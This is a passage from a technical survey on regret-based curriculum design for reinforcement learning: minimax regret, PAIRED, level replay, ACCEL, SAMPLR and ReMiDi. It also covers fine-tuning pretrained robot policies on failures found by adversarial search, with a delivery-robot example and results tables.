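|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive fast | 0 | 106 | 1 | 106 |
| Drive slowly | 120 | 0 | 2 | 120 |
| Stay put | 200 | 6 | 0 | 200 |

Minimax regret now selects driving fast, although a collision is as harmful as before. The engineers would have to lower the return for a collision from −100 to below −114 to make it select driving slowly again. Regret measures a late delivery and an injury on the same scale, so it produces caution only if the reward function penalizes harm heavily enough relative to what speed can gain in other scenarios.

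Dennis and colleagues proved that minimax regret never selects a policy that fails in a solvable scenario if the gap between success and failure returns is large enough. The theorem assumes that every return counts as either a success or a failure, that the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the range of returns within each group, and that some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. That policy's regret is always smaller than the gap, while any policy that fails in a solvable scenario has a regret at least as large as the gap.

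For the robot, every run without a collision counts as a success. In the first table, successes range from −2 to 10, a spread of 12, and a collision is 98 points below the worst of them, so the condition holds. In the second case the spread is 202, so the condition fails. It would hold only if a collision returned less than −204. That penalty is larger than this example needs, but engineers can check the condition without computing any regrets, using only the highest and lowest returns of harmless runs and the returns of harmful ones.

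The theorem does not cover policies that act partly at random. With the original returns, a robot that randomly drives fast in 1 of 54 rooms and slowly in the rest has a greatest regret of 1.98, slightly less than the 2 of a robot that always drives slowly. The first robot therefore ranks better under minimax regret, although it would hit 1 in 54 of the people who step out. A higher penalty reduces the share of fast driving that minimizes the greatest regret, but never to zero, so engineers who want to rule out such collisions need a separate constraint.

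The size of the penalty matters less when the robot can see the danger in time. A policy that drives fast in clear rooms and slowly when it sees a person has zero regret in both rooms, with either set of returns. The penalty then only has to outweigh what the robot would gain by driving fast past that person.

### PAIRED: a designer and two students

Computing regret exactly requires the best policy for every scenario, which engineers don't have. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, uses a second policy as a stand-in. It trains three networks: the designer, a student, which is the policy the engineers want, and a second student allied with the designer. Each round has four steps:

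1. The designer sets the scenario parameters.
2. Both students attempt the scenario several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the second student's best return minus the first student's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the first student to reduce this difference, and the second student and the designer to increase it.

If a scenario is impossible, both students fail and the designer gets no reward. The designer also gets no reward if both succeed easily. It gets the most reward from scenarios that the second student can handle and the first can't. If the students' reward also favours finishing quickly, the easiest of these scenarios give the highest regret, because the second student finishes them sooner. Once the first student has learned them, the designer has to find harder ones, which produces a curriculum without hand-set stages.

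Dennis and colleagues tested PAIRED on grid mazes in which the students saw only a small area at a time. The designer placed the student, the goal and up to 50 walls. The team then tested the trained students on mazes that people had designed. PAIRED's student solved a labyrinth in 40% of trials and a harder maze in 18%. A student trained against an adversary that minimized its return solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and one trained with domain randomization never solved either. The team also trained a simulated hopping robot while an adversary applied forces to its joints. When the team removed the limits on these forces, the return-minimizing adversary drove the robot's reward to zero, but PAIRED's designer kept the task possible. These experiments show that regret can keep training difficult yet feasible, but they don't test caution, because the agents could not harm anyone.

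The designer also needs a workable starting point. In one variant, the designer filled the maze square by square, and the student learned to solve only mazes with paths of about 2 steps, instead of about 15. Dennis and colleagues suspect that the untrained designer mostly produced impossible mazes. Both students would then fail, leaving the designer without a regret signal to learn from.

Selecting scenarios by low return can work better than selecting them by regret when impossible scenarios have already been removed. In *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, You, Ha and colleagues (2025) trained a program to cook with a partner in a simulated kitchen. When paired with a simulated human, the program scored higher on all five test layouts if the researchers had chosen its training layouts by low return instead of estimated regret. The researchers argue that regret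 measures missed opportunities, not how well two partners coordinate. But they had used a path-finding program to check that every training layout was solvable, which removed one of the main reasons to prefer regret. The result is still a reason for caution about using regret to train robots that share tasks with people, since a robot's return then depends on its partner as well as its own skill.

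### What the equilibrium guarantees

At a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Dennis and colleagues prove that if PAIRED reaches a Nash equilibrium, and the designer and second student together make the best possible reply to the first student, then the first student plays a minimax-regret policy.

The proof treats the designer and the second student as a single opponent in a zero-sum game. Let v be the regret at equilibrium. The opponent can't raise it, so v is the first student's greatest regret in any scenario. If another policy had a greatest regret below v, the first student could switch to it and bring its regret against the current opponent below v. No such switch exists at equilibrium, so no policy has a greatest regret below v.

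If the designer and the second student are each doing the best they can separately, but not together, the theorem guarantees only that the first student does at least as well as the second in every scenario. The first student can meet that standard and still be unsafe if the second is also unsafe. Suppose both students drive fast when a person steps out. Both get a return of −100, so the measured regret is 0, although the true regret is 106. The designer has no reason to choose that room, so neither student gets the practice it needs to learn to slow down.

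Training may also never reach an equilibrium. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) consider convergence unlikely when both the policies and the designer are neural networks, because such games are not generally known to converge. They replace the designer's network with a list of probabilities, one for each scenario in a fixed set, and add a bonus for spreading the probability across scenarios, so that any given student has exactly one best list. They prove that if the designer learns much faster than the student, training reaches a point where neither side can gain noticeably from a small change. This guarantee is weaker than minimax regret, because there may be a much safer policy that no series of small improvements would reach. The version they used in practice departs from some of the proof's assumptions to improve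 performance, and it beat earlier methods on two of three benchmarks.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) restates the original guarantee that a student at equilibrium can solve every solvable scenario if the rewards meet the requirements of the success-and-failure theorem.

### Regret that training cannot reduce

The delivery robot can't tell the three rooms apart in advance, so no policy can do best in all of them. If the robot can choose at random, its smallest possible maximum regret with the original returns is about 1.98. At that equilibrium, the designer selects the locked door about 80% of the time, the clear room 19% and the person 1%. The designer has no reason to change this mixture, even though the robot has nothing more to learn from it.

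We can now add a ramp that the robot can recognize, where braking earlier would gain 1.5 points. Because 1.5 is less than 1.98, the designer never selects the ramp, and the robot never learns to brake earlier there. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) call this problem regret stagnation in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. The minimax-regret guarantee still holds because a regret of 1.5 is within the bound, but it does not show whether the robot could do better on the ramp.

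Their remedy, ReMiDi, solves a series of games, starting with the ordinary minimax-regret game. It then fixes the policy's behaviour for every sequence of observations and actions that could occur in the scenarios the designer chose. The next game covers the remaining scenarios and lets the policy change only in situations it can distinguish from the earlier ones. For the delivery robot, the second game would include the ramp. Beukman and colleagues prove that each exact solution keeps the original bound and never increases the greatest regret on the remaining scenarios.

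In one experiment, the student had to pull the correct one of 64 levers. In some scenarios it could see which lever was correct, and in others it had to guess for ten times the reward. Ordinary regret-based training concentrated on the guessing scenarios, where neither method's student could succeed more than about 1 time in 64. When the correct lever was visible, ReMiDi's student learned to pull it, but the other student did not. In a second experiment, simulated robots had to either walk or guess an arbitrary action. In a walking test, an ant-shaped robot scored 257 after training with ReMiDi and −50 after ordinary regret-based training.

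Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to cause stagnation, and note that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that the usual estimates of regret are inaccurate, so training does not settle on the scenarios with the highest true regret. More accurate estimates could therefore make stagnation more common. ReMiDi also requires knowing which observations each scenario could produce, and this is difficult with a realistic camera and moving people.

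Several recent works, including *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), select scenarios by learnability instead of regret. This change alone would not prevent stagnation, because a scenario that depends on pure chance, like the slipping glass, can also keep the highest learnability score.

### How likely the scenario is

Minimax regret also ignores how often a scenario occurs. If a person steps out in one of a million rooms, always driving slowly gives up about two million points in the clear rooms to avoid a single loss of 106. Someone who still prefers the slow robot must think a collision should score far below −100. It is then better to correct that score, since the preference for the slow robot would disappear if fast deliveries became more valuable.

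The main argument for ignoring how often a scenario occurs is that rare scenarios can reveal whether a policy has learned the right goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) gives the example of a simulated mouse that searches a maze for cheese. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, a mouse that runs to that corner every time gets almost the best possible average return. A robot arm could similarly learn to move straight to the glass, which works at nearly every table but fails when a hand is in the way.

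They prove two results for returns between 0 and 1. If the scenarios that reveal a wrong goal make up at most a fraction ε of training, a policy can pursue that goal in all of them and still be within ε of the best average return. But a policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum falls at most ε short of the best average return under any mixture of the permitted scenarios, provided it can observe everything that distinguishes them. Otherwise, the shortfall can also include the regret that no policy can avoid.

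In experiments, domain randomization needed telling mazes in about 10% of training scenarios for two of the tasks and about 1% for the third. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, every regret-based method learned the right goal when 1% of scenarios were telling. The strongest method, which edited existing mazes and was given the best possible return in each, succeeded in all three tasks even when only 1 in 100,000 of the original scenarios was telling. But in a task with keys and chests, the same editing method did worse than domain randomization when it estimated the best return from past runs.

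These results support using regret to find rare mistakes, but only if the reward is correct in the rare scenarios. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption and note that reward functions are often wrong in such scenarios. Like other adversaries, a designer that searches for high regret does not account for harm that the reward leaves out.

### Best possible with what information?

When a hazard is hidden, regret depends on what information the ideal policy has. In the clear room, a robot gets the best return, 10, by driving fast, because nobody is behind the cupboard. Driving slowly has a regret of 2 in that room, even if it is the right decision for the real robot, which can't see behind the cupboard.

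Engineers could instead compare the robot with the best policy that has the same sensors. If a person steps out in 5% of rooms and the others are clear, driving slowly returns 7.9 on average and driving fast returns 4.5, so driving slowly has no regret. At 1%, driving fast is better, returning 8.9 compared with 7.98. This comparison is fairer to a cautious robot, but it requires a nominal distribution, which minimax regret was meant to avoid.

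*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) combines the two approaches in a method called SAMPLR. The designer may still choose scenarios with unusually many hidden hazards. At every step, however, a second simulator copies the visible situation and redraws the hidden part according to its real-world probability, given everything the policy has observed. The policy learns from the outcome in this second simulator, so it practises in difficult situations but learns the decisions that are best at the real frequency of hazards. Importance weighting also corrects for oversampled hazards, but it does so by reweighting the runs instead of redrawing the hidden hazards.

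One experiment tested SAMPLR on a simulated car racing on tracks with patches of invisible black ice. In the nominal distribution, ice covered about 6% of the track on average. The table gives average returns on new tracks.

| Training | Nominal amount of ice | Ice on 40% of the track |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 581 | 95 |
| Scenarios chosen by estimated regret | 543 | 43 |
| Regret, with ice always drawn at its nominal frequency | 618 | 75 |
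| SAMPLR | 616 | 195 |

Jiang and colleagues warned that a curriculum might show the car too much ice and make it drive slowly in good weather. In this experiment, choosing scenarios by regret showed the car less ice than domain randomization did. They think this happened because ice-free tracks allow higher returns, and regret grows with the returns at stake. Raising the value of deliveries in the clear room had the same effect on the delivery robot. SAMPLR gave the car more practice on ice without reducing its performance under nominal conditions.

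SAMPLR needs a simulator that can restart from any state and a good estimate of how common the hidden hazards are. Engineers may have such an estimate for icy roads but would probably have to guess for a home. If they guessed that a person steps out in 1% of rooms when the true figure was 5%, SAMPLR would teach the delivery robot to drive fast.

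## Estimating regret and applying it to robots

When engineers don't have the best possible policy, they have to estimate regret from runs of the policies they are training. The estimate determines which hazards the robot practises, so a poor one can cancel regret's theoretical advantages.

### Substitutes for the best policy

PAIRED uses the gap between its second student's best return and its first student's average return. Two other estimates need only one student. Most reinforcement learning algorithms already train a value estimate V(s) alongside the policy. This network predicts the return that the policy will collect from state s until the end of the run. At each step, the algorithm can compute how much better the run went than predicted:

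δₜ = rₜ + γ·V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward, and γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Positive value loss (PVL) adds up these differences from each step to the end of the run, replaces negative totals with zero, and averages over the T steps:

PVL = (1/T) · Σₜ max(0, Σₖ≥ₜ (γλ)^(k−t) · δₖ)

The factor λ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later differences. Maximum Monte Carlo return (MaxMC) uses the highest return R_max that the policy has achieved in the scenario so far:

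MaxMC = (1/T) · Σₜ (R_max − V(sₜ))

In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) proposed PVL and MaxMC as estimates of regret. They warn that PVL is highly biased because it depends on the current policy, which may be far from the best one. MaxMC removes part of this bias.

Suppose a run returns 1 if the arm avoids the hand and 0 if the arm hits it. To keep the arithmetic simple, let γ and λ equal 1 and let V stay constant during a run. The differences then add up to the final return minus V. The table shows the average estimates for three solvable scenarios with two value networks. One predicts the true success rate in each scenario, and the other predicts 0.8 everywhere.

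| Success rate p | True regret | PVL, accurate V | MaxMC, accurate V | PVL, V = 0.8 | MaxMC, V = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.2 |

If the value network is accurate, MaxMC equals the true regret once the arm has succeeded at least once, and PVL equals the learnability score p(1 − p). If the network instead predicts V = 0.8 for every scenario, PVL is 0.2p, which is highest for the scenario the arm has almost mastered. A network could easily make the same prediction everywhere if a jug hides the hand, because the scenarios look alike to the camera. PVL is also highest for the almost mastered scenario if the network is untrained and predicts zero, because PVL is then p.

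Neither estimate gives a high score to a scenario that the arm never solves, although the scenario's true regret is 1. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* makes a similar criticism. PVL is high when a run goes better than expected, but a hard scenario usually goes worse than expected. MaxMC is high only if at least one run goes very well.

Random outcomes inflate all three estimates. If the glass slips half the time whatever the arm does, the true regret is zero, but PVL is 0.25 and MaxMC is 0.5 even with an accurate value network. The gap between two equally good students with four attempts each averages 0.44, because the second student's best attempt nearly always succeeds.

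The gap between students can also reflect an accidental difference between them. When Jiang and colleagues trained simulated racing cars with PAIRED, the designer found simple tracks that happened to suit the second student. The first student ended up driving poorly even on simple tracks, and the tracks became easier during training instead of harder.

### Replaying useful scenarios

PAIRED's designer is a network that must learn to build useful scenarios, which is slow and often unstable. Prioritized level replay avoids this by drawing scenarios at random and storing the useful ones. In *Prioritized Level Replay*, Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020) developed the method for video games, where a scenario is called a level. They scored each level by the average size of the value network's errors, whether positive or negative. With 200 training levels per game, the method improved performance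 on unseen levels in 10 of 16 games.

The method ranks the stored scenarios by score. In its simplest form, it gives each a weight of 1/rank, so one scenario with a huge score can't take over training. It also replays scenarios that it hasn't used for a long time, because their scores describe an older policy. The probability of replaying scenario i is

P(i) = (1 − ρ)·P_score(i) + ρ·P_age(i)

where P_age is proportional to the time since the last replay. For example, suppose three scenarios rank first, second and third, and the algorithm last used them 10, 10 and 80 runs ago. With ρ = 0.3, their probabilities are 41%, 22% and 37%. The lowest-ranked scenario gets a lot of practice because its score is the most out of date.

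The original method also trains on the new random scenarios while scoring them. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues proved that this weakens the minimax-regret guarantee. At equilibrium, the policy's greatest regret can exceed the lowest possible value by up to

2·(B⁺ − B⁻)·(1 − q)

where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest possible returns and q is the share of training that uses replayed scenarios. If q is one half, this bound equals the full range of returns and guarantees nothing.

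Their robust version still runs the policy in new scenarios to score them, but updates the policy only on replayed ones. This makes the excess regret zero at equilibrium, but training is not guaranteed to reach one. On simulated copies of 20 Formula One tracks, policies trained this way scored higher than those trained with the original method, despite half as many updates. The robust version needs more simulation per update. In a later comparison by Rutherford and colleagues, it took 84 minutes to complete as many updates as the original method did in 42.

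### ACCEL: editing scenarios that are still difficult

Random sampling rarely produces a complicated scenario that is just within the policy's reach. ACCEL, introduced by Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, builds such scenarios from ones that were already useful:

1. Fill the store with simple scenarios, such as empty rooms.
2. Replay a stored scenario with a high estimated regret and train the policy on it.
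3. Make a few small random changes to it, such as adding or removing a wall.
4. Run the policy in the changed scenario without training, and store the scenario if its estimated regret is high.

Repeated edits can turn an empty room into a difficult maze. The method assumes that similar scenarios have similar regret. This seems reasonable for maze walls but less so for a robot arm, where moving a jug by a centimetre can hide a hand completely.

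In mazes much larger than those used in training, ACCEL's policies reached the goal in 53% of runs, compared with 25% for robust level replay. The team also trained a simulated two-legged walker on terrain with stumps, pits, stairs and rough ground. ACCEL's walker achieved about 75% of the best possible return, almost three times as much as the next best method. Starting with simple terrain mattered more for this result than editing did.

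The walker experiment also shows how a curriculum can produce useless caution. A fall cost 100 points, and much of the random terrain was too hard to learn from. The researchers suggest that walkers trained with the other methods may have learned to avoid falling without trying to move forward.

### What the estimates really select

Rutherford and colleagues tested whether PVL and MaxMC identify useful scenarios. Their main test, JaxNav, simulates a wheeled robot that must cross an 11-by-11-metre map using lidar, which measures distances with lasers. They took the best policy trained with level replay and MaxMC, collected 2,500 maps spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 100%, and ran the policy again on each map to compare the scores.

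MaxMC had no correlation with learnability and a slight positive correlation with success rate. PVL had a weak correlation with learnability, but its scores varied so much that maps the robot had mastered often ranked alongside useful ones. The researchers suspect the value network is the cause, because a robot that sees only part of the map can't predict its return well. The network that predicts 0.8 everywhere is an extreme case of this.

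The stored scenarios show the practical effect more clearly. The table gives averages over training.

| How the method chose scenarios | Mean success rate | Median success rate | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level replay with PVL | 85% | 96% | 0.01 |
| Level replay with MaxMC | 84% | 98% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 97% | 100% | 0.01 |
| Highest learnability | 59% | 61% | 0.22 |
| At random | 69% | 99% | 0.01 |

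Selecting scenarios by these estimates seems to have excluded many impossible ones, since the mean success rate was higher than with random selection. But the policy had already mastered most of the selected scenarios, and their average learnability was about as low as with random selection.

The alternative, sampling for learnability, measures success rates directly and trains on scenarios that the policy sometimes solves. To compare the methods, the team drew 10,000 random solvable scenarios and ran each policy ten times in each. For each policy, they selected the α percent of scenarios where it did worst, ran it again in those scenarios and reported the new success rate. This measure resembles conditional value at risk, but it selects the worst scenarios instead of the worst runs.

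The second set of runs keeps bad luck from being mistaken for a weakness. Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time in every scenario. If each scenario were run ten times, the policy would succeed in only about 58% of runs in the worst-looking 1% of scenarios. A second set of runs in those same scenarios would show a success rate of about 90%.

In single-robot JaxNav, all methods had similar average success rates, but sampling for learnability did better in the worst scenarios. When four robots shared a map, sampling for learnability clearly beat domain randomization, but the regret-based methods did not. True regret had worked as well as learnability on solvable maps, so the problem seems to be the estimates rather than regret itself. Level replay and ACCEL also improved when they used learnability instead of MaxMC.

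In this fast simulator, the extra runs cost little. Training a single JaxNav robot took 46 minutes, compared with 42 for ACCEL.

### Newer scores and their gains

Several newer methods try to choose better scenarios than PVL and MaxMC while still needing little computation. In *TRACED*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2025) add a second term to PVL, the average error of a network that predicts what the simulator will do next. They argue that a policy may also fall short because it misjudges the consequences of its actions. TRACED also favours scenarios if training on them was followed by a fall in the estimated regret of other scenarios. On 12 test mazes, its policies succeeded 1.22 times as often as ACCEL's after the same number of updates, with 6% more computing time.

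The prediction error would also stay high for the glass that slips at random, so TRACED could keep choosing a scenario the robot can no longer learn from. Its measure of benefit to other scenarios is also rough, because every scenario used in the same round gets equal credit for the improvement that follows.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* proposes an estimate called maximised negative advantage for environments that the designer builds during a run. It compares the highest return that V predicted during the run with the return that the policy then got. Suppose V rises to 0.9 as the arm approaches the glass, and the arm then hits the hand and gets a return of 0. PVL is zero for this run, but the new estimate can be as high as 0.9. An impossible scenario can also score highly if V is too high, so the method scores any scenario that the policy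 has never solved as zero. This again excludes solvable hazards that the policy can't yet handle.

The designer in the same paper adds each part of a maze only when the student is about to see it, so it can learn which addition caused trouble. PAIRED's designer gets only one score for the whole maze. The combination consistently beat earlier methods, by a larger margin in larger environments.

Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, dispense with regret and measure how much a scenario changes the policy. The algorithm makes a trial update with step size α, which moves the policy's parameters from θ_old to θ_new, and computes

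S = ‖θ_new − θ_old‖² / α

For a small step along the true gradient, S approximates the improvement in the policy's return in that scenario. But real updates are noisy, and a random outcome can move the parameters a long way without improving the policy. In the earlier example of a hand hidden behind a jug, the noise in one run was about 200 times as large as the true gradient.

On 12 test mazes, PACE's success rate was 96.4%, averaged over the middle half of the results, compared with 80.8% for the next best method. In Craftax, a survival game, the corresponding scores were 0.694 for PACE and 0.618 for robust level replay, but the confidence intervals overlap widely (0.53 to 0.85 and 0.36 to 0.83).

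The convergence proof by Monette and colleagues requires a score such as regret. But their largest gain, in a set of grid-world puzzles called XLand-Minigrid, came from learnability, which the proof does not cover. In ordinary grid mazes, where they could compute the true regret, using it gave by far the best results in the worst solvable scenarios. This supports the view that regret works well when engineers can measure it.

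These methods are hard to rank by their published gains. ACCEL clearly beat level replay in the study that introduced it, but in PACE's maze experiments the original level replay was the strongest competitor. Rutherford and colleagues found that most methods performed similarly on a standard set of hand-designed mazes. Details such as maze size and training length seem to matter about as much as the choice of score. Newer systems, such as the one in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, still use level replay as a component.

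### What has been shown on robots

Most of this evidence comes from grid mazes and games, where the agent moves one square at a time and can't hurt anyone. The experiments closest to robotics use simple physics or motion models.

| Simulated task | Tested by | Results reported |
|---|---|---|
| Car on a two-dimensional track | Jiang, Dennis and colleagues | Return |
| Two-legged walker in two dimensions | Parker-Holder and colleagues; Cho and colleagues | Return and success rate |
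| Wheeled robots with lidar | Rutherford and colleagues | Return and success rate |

None of these studies tested a physical robot, a drone or a robot arm, and none reported collisions separately, so there is little evidence that regret-based training makes robots safer. OpenAI's robot hand showed that an automatic curriculum can work on a physical machine, but that curriculum widened its ranges based on success instead of regret, and the task involved no danger to people.

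JaxNav is the most relevant of these tests. Rutherford and colleagues say its maps leave robots about as much room as those in an annual competition for real wheeled robots. They also expect that policies trained in JaxNav could be transferred to real robots, because another group had done this with a navigation policy from a simulator of similar detail. But JaxNav's maps contain only fixed obstacles and, in some tests, other robots. Monette and colleagues left JaxNav out of their experiments partly because results for a single robot had become "highly saturated", so the single-robot test may no longer distinguish good methods from better ones.

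JaxNav's reward would also be a poor choice around people. The robot gains 4 points for reaching the goal, loses 4 for a collision and loses 0.01 at every step. Because later rewards count for less (γ = 0.99), a robot that waits forever loses only about 1 point. If a collision ends the run and the goal is close, trying to reach it scores better than waiting whenever the chance of a collision is below about 62%. A perfect estimate of regret would only help the robot learn this trade-off more efficiently.

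In *Curriculum Generation under Structured Parametric Environments for Robust Navigation Policies*, Ray (2026) counted collisions, but the method does not use regret. It raises the difficulty limits of a simulated driving task by following the gradient of the value estimate. The table compares its results with those of simpler kinds of training, averaged over five training runs.

| Training | Average reward | Collisions | Track tiles covered |
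|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest setting only | 540 | 1.85 | 213 |
| Random settings | 557 | 1.18 | 208 |
| Difficulty raised at a fixed pace | 617 | 0.39 | 214 |
| Ray's method | 650 | 0.60 | 227 |

Both curricula reduced collisions considerably, but the policy with the highest reward had about 45% more collisions per tile than the policy trained at a fixed pace. The task deducts 50 points for each collision and awards 1,000 for a complete track, so a car can make up for hitting an obstacle by covering another 5% of the track.

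Ray found a similar mismatch with a two-legged walker. The walker with the highest reward fell into 10.9% of the pits it met, compared with 7.2% for one trained only on the easiest terrain. Engineers choosing between the policies by reward alone would have missed the safer one.

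## Fine-tuning pretrained robot policies on found failures

Most of the curricula described so far trained small policies from scratch. Retraining a large VLA model from scratch each time a search finds a weakness would cost far too much, so engineers train the existing policy further on the failures. Most studies of this approach measure only whether the robot then finishes more tasks. A smaller group, including SafeVLA and its successors, scores harm separately.

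### From a failed run to a training signal

Suppose a search finds a layout in which the arm hits a hand resting beside the glass. The failed run contains no good behaviour for the policy to imitate, so engineers need a way to produce better behaviour in the same layout.

One way to fine-tune the policy is to train it with reinforcement learning in the layout where it failed. Nobody has to know the right movement in advance, but the policy has to find it by chance sometimes.

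Demonstrations avoid this problem. A person steers the arm round the hand, or a motion planner computes a path, and the policy learns to copy the movement. Collecting demonstrations can be slow, though, because a person may need an hour to record a hundred on a real robot.

Engineers can also write a recovery program that takes over partway through a failed run. The simulator restores the scene from a chosen moment, the program completes the step, and the policy learns from the recording. If the program takes over after the gripper has hit a person's hand, the policy learns what to do after an injury. To learn to prevent the injury, it needs recordings that start earlier, while the arm can still stop in time.

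Whichever method they use, engineers usually mix in data from ordinary runs. The same network parameters control the arm in every scenario, so an update that corrects its behavior in the layout with the hand can also make it worse at picking up a glass when nobody is there. Ordinary runs counteract this and also provide examples where caution is unnecessary. Without them, a policy trained only on layouts where it should wait can learn to wait everywhere.

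### Searching over the shape of a plug

*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang et al., 2025) searches over an object's shape by controlling it with a few surface points. "Handle" points move, "anchor" points stay fixed, and a solver smoothly bends the rest of the surface to fit. On a USB plug, the anchors preserve the connector that goes into the socket, while the part in the gripper changes shape. A vision-language model can propose the handle points, with instructions to prefer shapes that resemble real objects and are likely to make the policy fail. The model sometimes failed on USB plugs, so engineers can also choose the points by hand.

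The search works much like the cross-entropy method. It tests ten shapes per round for ten rounds, simulating the policy with each shape from many starting positions. It then copies the shapes with the lowest success rates into the next round and randomly shifts half of their handle points. A search takes half an hour to four hours on one graphics card. Engineers can also cap the average distance that the handle points move, and the program then scales any larger change down to the limit.

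On 22 household objects, the search reduced a grasping program's success rate by an average of 76% relative to the original shapes, or 58% with the cap. Random changes to the same handle points reduced it by 65%, so the program was fragile even without a targeted search. All these figures are for the worst shape tried for each object, so they partly reflect unlucky runs.

Tests on a real arm remove that doubt for the plugs. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of an insertion policy on each of two plug shapes found for it. They used reinforcement learning in simulation, with the normal plug mixed in. They then 3D-printed the plugs and ran 40 trials per shape on the real arm, without further training on it.

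| Policy | Where tested | Normal plug | Shape 1 | Shape 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Simulation | 96% | 25% | 45% |
| Original | Real arm | 90% | 22.5% | 55% |
| Fine-tuned on shape 1 | Simulation | 87.5% | 87.8% | not reported |
| Fine-tuned on shape 1 | Real arm | 85% | 90% | not reported |
| Fine-tuned on shape 2 | Simulation | 96% | not reported | 93.8% |
| Fine-tuned on shape 2 | Real arm | 95% | not reported | 82.5% |

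The repairs clearly worked on the shapes used in training, which shows that both shapes were solvable, and they carried over to the real arm. But the paper overstates the result when it describes performance on the normal plug as preserved for the policy fine-tuned on shape 1. In simulation, that policy's failure rate on the normal plug rose from 4% to 12.5%. With 128 trials per simulated test, the increase is unlikely to be chance. On the real arm, the policy had only two more failures in 40 trials, which could easily be chance.

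This may be because the policy's only inputs are the positions of the joints, the gripper and the target. It can infer the plug's shape only from how the arm moves on contact, so it may have settled on a compromise between the two plugs. Another policy, which received a 3D scan of the scene, trained on five found shapes at once. Its success rate rose from 31% to 81% on those shapes and stayed about the same on the normal plug.

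Goel and colleagues did not test either copy on the other copy's shape, though they had printed both plugs. They also report no tests on new shapes and no second search. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning can repair known failures, but not that it makes the arm better at inserting misshapen plugs in general.

It also gives no evidence of caution, because a trial counts as a success if the plug ends up in the socket, however hard the arm pushed. A policy that pressed harder could score better, and a trial in which the arm stopped on meeting unexpected resistance would count as a failure.

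### Predicting failures from edited photographs

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) looks for failures without a simulator. An image-editing model alters camera images from the start of ordinary runs by changing the lighting, recolouring the table, or adding a trash can or a person. A vision-language model then picks the best of four edits or rejects them all.

The next step is to measure how unfamiliar each edited image is to the policy. The policy's network converts every image into a list of numbers, and the unfamiliarity score is the average distance from that list to the closest ones from ordinary training images. The researchers set a threshold so that the share of ordinary images above it equals the policy's ordinary failure rate. The predicted success rate in a new condition is then

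R ≈ 1 − α

where α is the share of edited images above the threshold. If the policy fails in 35% of ordinary runs, the threshold flags 35% of ordinary images. If it flags 90% of the images with a different table height, the predicted success rate there is 10%.

The predictions were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other, in more than 500 trials on a real robot under twelve conditions. Some weaknesses were hard to guess. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, but a person standing close to the table made little difference.

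Majumdar and colleagues then recorded about 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions where they had predicted one policy would do worst: blue light, a blue table and a different table height. They fine-tuned the policy on batches with 80% old data and 20% new. There were more than 3,000 old demonstrations, so training used each new one at least 2.5 times as often as each old one. Success rates rose 2- to 7-fold in the three conditions, and 2- to 5-fold under other lights and table colours with no new demonstrations. Performance in ordinary conditions improved too.

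The policy also improved under other lights and colours, so it learned more than the three conditions themselves. However, the study compares the fine-tuned policy only with the original, so it doesn't show whether 300 demonstrations from the worst predicted conditions helped more than 300 from other conditions would have.

The result with the person is the most interesting for safety. The study counts the policy as fairly robust to people because the robot still grasped the objects, but the study did not measure how close the arm came to anyone. The prediction method doesn't measure this distance either. A low unfamiliarity score means the network responded to the scene much as if the person weren't there. This is good for finishing the task but worrying if the robot is supposed to slow down near people.

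### RoboCoEvo: recoveries written by an AI agent

By late 2026, several groups had automated the whole cycle of finding failures, producing corrections and retraining. Qi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCoEvo*, use a language model, GPT-6 Astra, as the engineer:

1. Run the policy 50 to 200 times per task in simulation.
2. The agent reviews a sample of the failed runs and groups them by cause, such as a robot that can't open a drawer because both its hands are full.
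3. For each group, the agent writes a detector program that finds the moment of failure, and an earlier moment when the failure was still avoidable, in all failed runs.
4. It also writes a recovery program that completes the step from those moments. The program must succeed in at least 70% of cases held back for testing.
5. The simulator slightly varies the restored scenes, runs the recovery program in each and keeps the successful recordings.
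6. Fine-tune the policy on equal amounts of original demonstrations and corrections, then start again.

| Simulated benchmark | Success before | After round 1 | After round 2 | Targeted failures the policy recovered from, before and after both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEHAVIOR-1K (long household tasks) | 23% | 29% | 34% | 28%, 56% |
| RoboTwin (two-armed table tasks) | 79% | 90% | 93% | 18%, 54% |
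| RoboCasa (kitchen tasks) | 79% | 88% | 91% | 35%, 62% |

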